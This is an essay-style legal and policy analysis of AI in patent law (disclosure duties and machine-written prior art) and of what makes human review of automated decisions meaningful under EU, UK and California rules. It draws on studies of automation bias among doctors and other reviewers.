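### Patents on AI methods

A company with a private AI model cannot assume that readers of its patent have one like it. Inventors have had a similar problem with living cells, which a reader may be unable to recreate from a written description. *Wands* explains that inventors can deposit the cells in a public collection that supplies samples. Patent offices could accept deposits of AI models too, though many companies would probably prefer a narrower patent to giving away the model.

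For inventions that use AI, the European Patent Office's 2026 guidelines require applicants to disclose mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail for the skilled person to reproduce the invention across the whole claim without undue burden, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk. The results must be repeatable, and the application must make it "credible" that the invention achieves its stated effect. The office had already warned about training data in its 2024 guidelines, as JD Supra's *Navigating the New Landscape of AI Patent Protection* notes. Without enough detail, an application may be only "an invitation to a research programme", much the same complaint the Supreme Court made about Amgen.

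AI reduces the need for a patent to explain routine programming much more than the need to disclose data. Suppose a patent claims software that predicts when a pump will fail, and describes making it by training a neural network on recordings of failing pumps. A reader with an AI coding tool could probably build the network in an afternoon, but if only the applicant has such recordings, the tool cannot supply them.

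American practice is less specific. The patent office's November 2025 guidance on AI-assisted inventions sets no standard for disclosure, according to *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI Assisted Inventions* by AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers. AIPPI would assume that the skilled person uses AI only if the average person in the field would be expected to. Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements* reports that in January 2026 the office's appeal board reversed the rejection of a patent application for sonar that uses machine learning, finding that the examiner had set the standard for disclosure too high.

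### When machine-written text counts as prior art

Whether an earlier document can block a patent also depends on the skilled reader. An invention is not new if a single earlier publication describes it, which patent lawyers call anticipation. The US statute requires the document to have been available to the public and does not mention who wrote it. An AI-generated text on a dated, searchable website should therefore count if interested people could have found it with reasonable diligence, but an answer in one user's private chat usually should not.

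Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* argues that an inventor might disclose her idea by typing it into a chatbot that retains it and can repeat it to others. A challenger who uses this argument against a patent should have to show that someone else could actually have got the idea from the chatbot before the filing date.

To anticipate an invention, a publication must also be enabling, but this test is much easier than the one Amgen failed. Under *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), in the US examiners' manual, a publication is presumed enabling unless the applicant proves otherwise. The author need not have made the thing or shown that it works. A publication that names something is not enabling if readers could not make it without undue experimentation, but it can still count as evidence of obviousness.

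In *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied these rules to two Agilent patents on chemically modified molecules that guide the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In an earlier, abandoned application, another company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, had predicted that such molecules would work but reported no tests. Agilent said that the application covered "over a quadrillion quadrillion possible combinations". The court still upheld the decision against Agilent's patents because an earlier document needs to enable only one thing that the later patent claims (Patently-O, *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Agilent's appeal on 30 March 2026 (Kass, *High Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute*, 2026).

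Testing 26 antibodies may not be enough to support a broad patent, because the patent owner wants to exclude everyone from a whole class. A single untested prediction can still defeat a later patent, because the challenger only has to show that the public already had one member of the class.

The presumption that prior art is enabling is harder to defend. Crouch points out in *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025) that publication once involved some gatekeeping, but preprint servers and AI-generated text do not. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement* (2025), he warns that challengers could search billions of plausible AI disclosures and use hindsight to pick the ones that turned out to be correct. Agilent Technologies adds in its *Reply Brief* (2026) that a patent owner's own research may be the only evidence that the earlier prediction was right.

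Better AI would make this problem worse. Under the examiners' manual, the public already has an invention if the skilled person could make it by combining the published description with her own knowledge. As her tools improve, she can make inventions from vaguer descriptions, so more machine-written speculation becomes enabling.

### Whether bulk publication can block patents

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These manuscripts don't prevent anyone from patenting a theorem, because pure mathematics is not patentable, but a company could publish engineering ideas at the same rate.

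Bulk publication works best for blocking patents on small improvements. Holman, Kenton and Kelly (2024), in *Top 5 potential implications of AI generated prior art on patent law*, note that disclosure services could generate many variations on one technical idea, often without experimental data. Suppose a bottle cap can be made with any of 6 materials, 10 thread shapes, 5 seals and 8 vents. A company could describe and publish all 2,400 combinations in a day. An engineer who later discovered that one of them never leaks could not patent that cap, because any competent manufacturer could already have made it from the description.

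Nobody could do the same with antibodies. The combination lock in *Amgen* has about 10¹³⁰ possible combinations, and a publisher that had posted a trillion every second since the universe began would have covered almost none of them. The publisher would need a model to choose promising designs. If that model were in common use, its top choices would often be obvious even if nobody had published them, so bulk publication would matter more for lower-ranked designs.

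Courts can also distinguish a specific example from a vast range of possibilities. Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit Clarifies That Enablement of Prior Art Is a Separate* explains that the court in *Agilent* relied on specific sequences with chemical changes that scientists had used for decades. The court contrasted them with an earlier case in which a document covered an extensive range of compounds and doses without enough direction. But AI can write out specific examples as easily as general formulas, so this distinction will not stop a publisher that lists a million individual molecules.

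If one of those molecules later turns out to be a good drug, the company that discovers this may be unable to patent the molecule and may decide not to pay for trials. It could try to patent the medical use instead, but the published text might block that too if it included a prediction of that use, since prior art needs no proof that a treatment works. Requiring challengers to prove that an unreviewed text is enabling would give the company some protection. A special rule for AI-generated text would be harder to enforce, because a publisher could put a person's name on the text.

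## What makes human review of a decision meaningful

Unlike patent law, which uses a hypothetical skilled person, rules on automated decisions depend on whether a real person is involved. If a company lets software refuse loans or reject job applicants without meaningful human involvement in each decision, it takes on extra duties and, in the European Union, may be breaking the law. Regulators still use a benchmark person, though, comparing the company's reviewers with an imagined one who has the knowledge, time and authority to change the result.

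### Article 22 and the word "solely"

In 1978, France barred its courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, and it now appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person, relies "solely" on automated processing to make it, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

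An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Under guidelines that European regulators first adopted in 2017, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the regulators' warning against "fabricating human involvement" and their requirement that oversight be more than "a token gesture". A reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not settle how much consideration is enough.

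In the best-known penalty, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this would be the second-largest GDPR fine yet. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority did not have to decide whether a reviewer had done enough. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and has appealed.

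Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed fraud cases before it dismissed drivers. In 2023, the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or what qualified them to judge the cases.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan. After a bank refused one applicant, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores.

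The judges wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, she could ask it for an explanation, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but could reply that it had made no decision.

The ruling makes the legal position of a company that sells scores depend on how its customers use them. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with low scores. The first refuses 990 of them after a glance. The second reads payslips and bank statements and refuses 700. SCHUFA has probably made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, although it sold both banks the same product. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells employers scores for job applicants.

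Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider package, but an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they agree on new wording, the existing article applies.

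### How Britain rewrote the rule

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
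- **Article 22B** restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for the solely automated decisions that remain lawful. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention.
- **Article 22D** lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

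In the EU, a significant automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is usually lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards. So if the human review is a sham, a German bank may have had no right to make the decision, while a British bank may have been entitled to make it but failed to tell the customer that it was automated.

The Act sets a weaker test than "meaningful" involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer who could have intervened but never looked would satisfy that test but not Article 22A, which requires actual involvement.

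### The regulator's five criteria

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, a human reviewer should meet five criteria:

1. She reviews the decision at a point when her review can affect the outcome.
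2. She is able to influence the outcome.
3. She has the discretion and authority to change the decision.
4. She has enough training and expertise to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The second and third criteria differ because a reviewer can have authority without any practical way of using it. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. He sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. Reviewers may also be afraid to use a power they have. Staff at Polish job centres could correct an algorithm that profiled unemployed people, but they rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check.

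The ICO would apply its criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. An employer that checks 50 of 1,000 rejections may learn how often its software makes mistakes, but no human has been involved in the other 950 decisions. The reviewer must also act before the decision takes effect. This arrangement is often called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or can change an output before anyone acts on it. People who designed the software or typed in the data do not count as reviewers, because they never considered the result for a particular person.

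A review can be simple and still count as meaningful. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The Dutch authority gives a similar example in which the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In both cases, the reviewer adds something because she can consider an explanation that the system has no field for.

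The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow. The final guidance may not be much more precise than the draft, because the ICO considered grading degrees of human involvement and saying which were meaningful, but chose a less detailed option. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft's likely impact, rated the more ambitious plan, which also included a review of technical measures, as hard to deliver.

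### Red, amber and green applicants

The ICO has used these ideas to assess recruitment. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Most thought their software only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. Hiring managers could see every applicant's score and answers, but often seemed unlikely to read low scorers' answers.

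In the ICO's case study, software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped these rejections, which are therefore solely automated even though she clicked the button to reject the applicants.

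One recruitment process can therefore produce both kinds of decision. If a human weighs up the answers of applicants marked green but not those marked red, the employer cannot use its review of the green applicants to defend its treatment of the red ones. In a contrasting example where the human review is meaningful, a recruiter goes through every applicant's score, profile and answers, and can also consult CVs, before deciding whom to reject.

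The sample was small and the employers volunteered, so these findings don't measure how common the problem is across the economy. They are still worrying, because the employers with the most to hide probably didn't volunteer. They also cast doubt on organisations' descriptions of their own practice. In a government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but the manager in the case study could also have honestly said that she checks the outputs.

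The assessment also reports that 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that many businesses make automated decisions without realising it.

### What five minutes costs

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, each containing 1,200 words of answers. At 240 words a minute, a manager would need five minutes to read each application and about 83 hours to read them all. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she finishes in 5.6 hours but can read only 80 words of each. She could perhaps confirm that the score belongs to the right person, but not form her own view of the answers.

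Now suppose the software rates 700 applicants red, 200 amber and 100 green. The employer has several options.

| What the employer does | Human hours | Likely position in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 20 seconds on everyone | 5.6 | Most decisions solely automated |
| Spends five minutes on everyone | 83.3 | Meaningful involvement, if the reviewer also has the necessary skill and authority |
| Spends five minutes on green and amber, and three seconds on red | 25.6 | Red rejections solely automated, and unlawful without safeguards |
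| Lets software reject red openly, spends five minutes on the rest, and gives 15 minutes to each of 70 people who ask for a review | 42.5 | Lawful if the employer provides all the safeguards |

The last option takes about half as long as reading everything, and it still takes less time if fewer than about 233 of the 700 red applicants ask for a review. An employer that expects few requests therefore has a reason to admit that its software makes the decisions. Applicants would at least know how the decision was made, but no human would ever read the answers of people who are too discouraged or busy to ask.

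Five minutes is not a legal minimum, and the Dutch authority declined to set one because the right amount of time depends on the decision. The employer may be able to reduce the number of applications people must review without automating a judgement. In the ICO's view, software that applies a simple rule chosen in advance by a human is not making its own decision. If the job involves driving a lorry and 400 applicants have no lorry licence, the employer could use software to remove them. Reading the other 600 applications at five minutes each would take 50 hours.

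### California's shorter definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its own rules in 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement.

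Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If no such reviewer takes part, the business must notify people beforehand, answer questions about how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out.

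California's definition omits the word "meaningful", but requiring the reviewer to analyse the output has much the same effect. The manager who glances at red applicants would fail in California too. A Californian reviewer has to know what a score of 35 means and how to use it. The clearest difference from the ICO's draft is that a British reviewer should also understand the system's logic.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

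The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but it mainly regulates the product. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff and that banks use to score borrowers.

1. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
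3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build them in where this is technically feasible, or identify measures that the organisation using the system can take.
4. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use or follow the output, and stop the system safely.
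5. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The powers in the fourth paragraph suit different situations. A stop button matters for a machine that could injure someone within seconds, but an applicant whom the software has already rejected needs a reviewer who can reverse the result. The duty concerning automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is modest. The provider has to help overseers remain aware of the tendency, but being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it.

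The fifth paragraph is the strictest. It requires at least two people to confirm a match separately, and the separation is essential. Suppose the software wrongly matches a passer-by to a wanted suspect, and each officer would wrongly confirm such a match 20% of the time. If the officers make independent mistakes, both will confirm it only 4% of the time. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Officers working separately can still make the same mistake because the two faces look alike, so the benefit will usually be smaller than in this calculation. EU or national legislation can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

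None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment and credit scoring, but legislators postponed them in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) by CMS, a law firm, which Microsoft promoted, explains that legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were not ready and some countries had not appointed the bodies that will assess compliance.

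The delay may last longer for some people than the new dates suggest, because a system already on the market by the deadline is exempt from the requirements unless the provider later changes it substantially. An employer could buy recruitment software in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply to the decisions that employers and banks make with such systems.

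### A well-designed system and an empty review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers how a system is designed, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers how each decision is made. A provider that sells recruitment software with clear explanations, published error rates and an easy way to reverse any result may have met Article 14. If the employer then gives its manager 20 seconds per applicant, the rejections can still be solely automated under Article 22. Conversely, a badly designed tool may fail Article 14 even though the decisions are not solely automated, because the manager reads every application in full and decides for herself.

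The AI Act partly addresses the gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But this duty only covers staffing, and a well-trained manager may still skip reviewing an application on a busy day.

| | ICO's draft criteria | California's rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must understand | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret the output |
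| What she must consider | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | No fixed list |
| Her power over the result | Authority to change it | Authority to make or change it | Ability to disregard, override or reverse it |
| What a regulator would examine | Her part in each decision | Her part in each decision | The system's design and the choice of overseers |

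A test of each decision protects the individual better, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector can examine a product's controls once for thousands of customers, but needs records to find out whether a manager really considered a particular application. This is presumably why the ICO tells organisations to keep them. A log of how long the manager had the application open would be better evidence than a ticked box marked "reviewed".

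### The reviewer who always agrees

Suppose a bank employee reviews a system's loan decisions and has never changed one. She may not be reading them, or the system may have been right every time.

If a reviewer never disagrees, how much that shows depends on the number of cases. If a careful reviewer would disagree with one decision in 200, there is a 37% chance that 200 randomly chosen decisions contain nothing to correct. Agreeing with all 200 is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance falls to less than 1%, so the bank should investigate a reviewer who agrees with all of them. The Dutch authority also treats the rate at which reviewers reject outputs as a starting point for investigation, not as proof.

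It also suggests inserting deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the bank inserts ten, a reviewer who notices half of such errors has a 0.1% chance of missing them all. The bank would have to use invented customers or correct the results before they affected anyone. The bank should also tell staff that the purpose is to test the process, because close monitoring can make them less willing to disagree with the software.

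The ICO's first criterion requires a review to have an "actual impact" on the outcome. Taken literally, this would mean that an honest reviewer who always agrees with the AI is never meaningfully involved, however carefully she reads. It would also encourage her to change a few correct decisions to prove that she was paying attention. A better test is whether she would have changed the decision if the file had given her a reason to.

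*SCHUFA* raises a similar problem, because a bank that almost always follows a score appears to draw strongly on it. The bank could address this by having its reviewer decide some cases before she sees the score. If she agrees with the system in 98 of 100 such cases, her agreement probably reflects her own judgement of the evidence. The Dutch authority calls this technique cognitive forcing, and it is similar to the double reading that made mock jurors more sympathetic to a radiologist.

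None of these legal tests requires the review to make decisions more accurate. Suppose a bank's system makes five mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a conscientious reviewer corrects three of them but wrongly reverses 12 good decisions. The bank ends up with 14 mistakes, but her involvement was still meaningful in law. One defence of this rule is that people have an interest in being heard by someone who can consider unusual circumstances, even if that person is sometimes wrong. This defence is stronger for a decision about taking a child into care than for one about a credit card limit.

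### The reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning

A modern AI system may combine thousands of measurements in a way that nobody, including its developers, can trace. Respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation on its guidance said that meaningful intervention becomes impossible if an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Several of them pointed to techniques that can explain a system's outputs.

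Whether this reviewer passes depends partly on what the ICO means by "logic". If she had to trace every step from the data to the score, no reviewer could pass for many current systems, and organisations would have to treat all those systems' decisions as automated. The Dutch authority asks for a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. By that standard, she could pass if she knew which information the system uses, which factors matter most, how often it is wrong and which groups it tends to score wrongly. This less demanding reading seems more likely, because the ICO presents meaningful involvement as a practical option for employers that use AI.

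A reviewer can also check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. The manager who reads an applicant's answers may conclude that she is well qualified without knowing why the software rated her red. This does not work when a human cannot interpret the evidence. If a system suspects fraud because of a faint pattern in 40,000 transactions, the reviewer may see only a list of ordinary payments. Htin's point about the burden of checking what humans cannot see also applies to the reviewer.

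She can still look for evidence elsewhere by phoning the customer, asking for receipts or checking whether a misplaced comma caused an unusually large payment. If she has the time and authority to do this, and releases the money when the explanation is convincing, she influences the outcome even without understanding the pattern. She has no influence if she is instructed to freeze every account that scores above 90.

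The bank may have to obtain an explanation anyway. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. According to Rijo, the organisation cannot refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret, and has to submit the claim to the competent authority or a court. A bank that can explain its system well enough for a customer to contest a decision should be able to explain it to the reviewer too. The Dutch authority also suggests teams in which a lending expert works with a colleague who understands the algorithm.

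### The reviewer who uses a second AI

Article 22A, the ICO's criteria and California's definition do not directly address a hiring manager who uses a second AI system to check the first, but all three require a human to take part. If both systems recommend rejecting an applicant and the manager clicks "confirm" without reading anything, the decision is still solely automated. The rule on biometric identification is clearer because it requires two people, and software cannot replace either of them.

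The question is harder when a second AI system directs the manager's attention. Suppose that 35 of the 700 red applicants deserve an interview. The second system rereads all 700 applications and picks out 100 that the first may have misjudged, including 28 of the 35. The manager spends five minutes on each of the 100, or 8.3 hours in total, and selects all 28 for interviews. Reading all 700 at that pace would have taken her 58 hours.

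The applicants are much better off than they would be with a manager who glances at every red score. But 600 of them have had no human involvement, because software chose which cases the reviewer would see. The ICO's objection to spot checks applies even though these checks are well chosen. A British employer can use this method if it provides the safeguards for the people whose applications nobody read. An employer in the EU would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

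The benefit depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If they come from the same developer or learned from similar data, the second may make many of the same mistakes as the first and pick out only seven of the 35. The employer could then take their agreement as stronger confirmation than it is. It could test for this by giving both systems the applications of past hires who proved good at the job.

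Another approach is to have the second AI highlight the passages in every application that most strongly contradict the first system's score. The manager could then read them along with the CV. At 90 seconds each, 1,000 applications would take 25 hours. This has a better chance of counting as meaningful involvement, because she looks at evidence about each applicant and decides for herself. She would need access to the full applications, and should regularly read some in full to find out what the highlighting misses. If she reads only the second system's conclusion that the score "appears correct", she is in the same position as the manager who glanced at the red scores.

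Under an AI-equipped benchmark, reviewers might eventually be expected to use such aids, just as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects some professionals to use AI. But AI alone cannot satisfy the present test. An employer that relies only on two AI systems fails, while a manager who reads every application without AI passes, even if she makes more mistakes than the two systems would.

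## Whether people can do the checking the law asks for

Whether a human reviewer makes an automated system's decisions more accurate depends on three rates. The system is wrong at a rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Her work reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

A reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she removes more than she adds. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and is wrong 2% of the time. It makes 200 errors, and a reviewer who catches 30% of them removes 60. If she also overrides 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, she adds 294. The organisation ends up with 434 errors, more than twice as many as it would have had without her. Even if she caught all 200 original errors, it would still have the 294 she added.

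The same reviewer would have been useful with a worse system.

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 240 | 1,640 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 970 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 294 | 434 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 300 | 307 | 0.03% |

As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. With the best system in the table, she would do more harm than good if she wrongly overrode more than about three outputs in 10,000. She could make fewer wrong overrides by trusting the system more, but she would also catch fewer errors. If she agreed with everything, she would spoil no correct outputs and catch no errors.

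The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. With the 2% system, she adds 4.9 errors for each one she removes, so her work is still worthwhile if the errors she removes do, on average, more than 4.9 times as much harm as those she adds. A missed brain bleed is easily that much worse than an unnecessary second scan, but it is much less obvious that wrongly granting a loan is five times worse than wrongly refusing one.

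An organisation can also make overriding harder by requiring a second person to confirm each override. Suppose the second person reviews the 354 overrides with the same rates as the first but makes independent mistakes. She would confirm about 18 of the good overrides and nine of the bad ones, leaving 191 errors instead of 434. Real reviewers would do worse, because a case that misleads one person often misleads another.

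### Following wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments on checking AI involve doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

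About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the inserted errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Regulators treat training as part of a reviewer's competence, but the training these doctors received did not prevent automation bias. Training may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

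Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The lower figures are estimates of *c*, so a reviewer who catches 30% of errors is not unusually careless. The estimates come from a simulated product that was wrong unusually often, and they may not carry over to a hospital.

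Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Explaining the AI's output is a less reliable remedy than having doctors form their own view first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations of the AI's output.

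### Rejecting right advice

Doctors also trust AI too little, which raises *f*. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but giving them its results did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory ran the study, attributes this to the radiologists giving the AI's output less weight than it deserved. Medical Economics notes that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, the people most likely to be chosen as reviewers.

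Both mistakes appear in a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

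That is a good result for AI as an adviser, but a legal reviewer's job is to improve on what the AI would have decided alone. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up right on 31 of its 92 errors, so *c* was about 34%. They ended up wrong on 67 of the 644 decisions it got right, so *f* was about 10%. Judged as reviewers, they raised the number of errors from 92 to 128, even though they had formed their own opinions first, as advice on avoiding automation bias recommends.

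When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who thought that none of the sources attached to the AI's answer supported it kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the results suggest a problem for rules that rely on explanations to help reviewers, because evidence that looks convincing makes people more likely to accept bad advice as well as good.

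### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. By that measure, a team can fall short even if it beats an unaided person, as the dermatology doctors did, because the AI alone may do better still. People sometimes misquote the result as showing that the combination did worse than both.

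Results varied by task. Combinations of people and AI did well on tasks where people alone outperformed AI and on tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan. Where AI alone was better, giving people the final say made the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, which AI alone did with 73% accuracy. The law mostly requires human review of decisions, not of creative work, and it has no exception for decisions that AI makes better than people do.

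Those experiments are old by the standards of AI, but newer trials with doctors have mostly produced similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it. In a later trial by Goh's group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as either a first or a second opinion for doctors. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, as *AI Consilium* reports, but neither clearly beat AI alone.

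A larger trial suggests that this is partly a failure to use good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US doctors to write treatment plans for real cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor wrote two plans with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores but still left them below many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and often left out its valuable suggestions. If they had included those suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' and the AI's.

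Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI advice were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's recommendations can easily miss these errors, because each recommendation may be correct even though the most important one is missing. To catch the omission, she has to work out at least part of the answer herself, which takes much of the time the AI was meant to save.

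### Where people do check well

Checking works best when the reviewer has a separate way to find the answer. A lawyer who looks up citations in a database of judgments will catch nearly every invented case and almost never reject a real one. Because *c* is near 100% and *f* is near zero, this check reduces errors however good the AI becomes. The duty courts impose on lawyers is therefore much more realistic than a duty to judge whether a fraud score is right by looking at the same transactions as the software.

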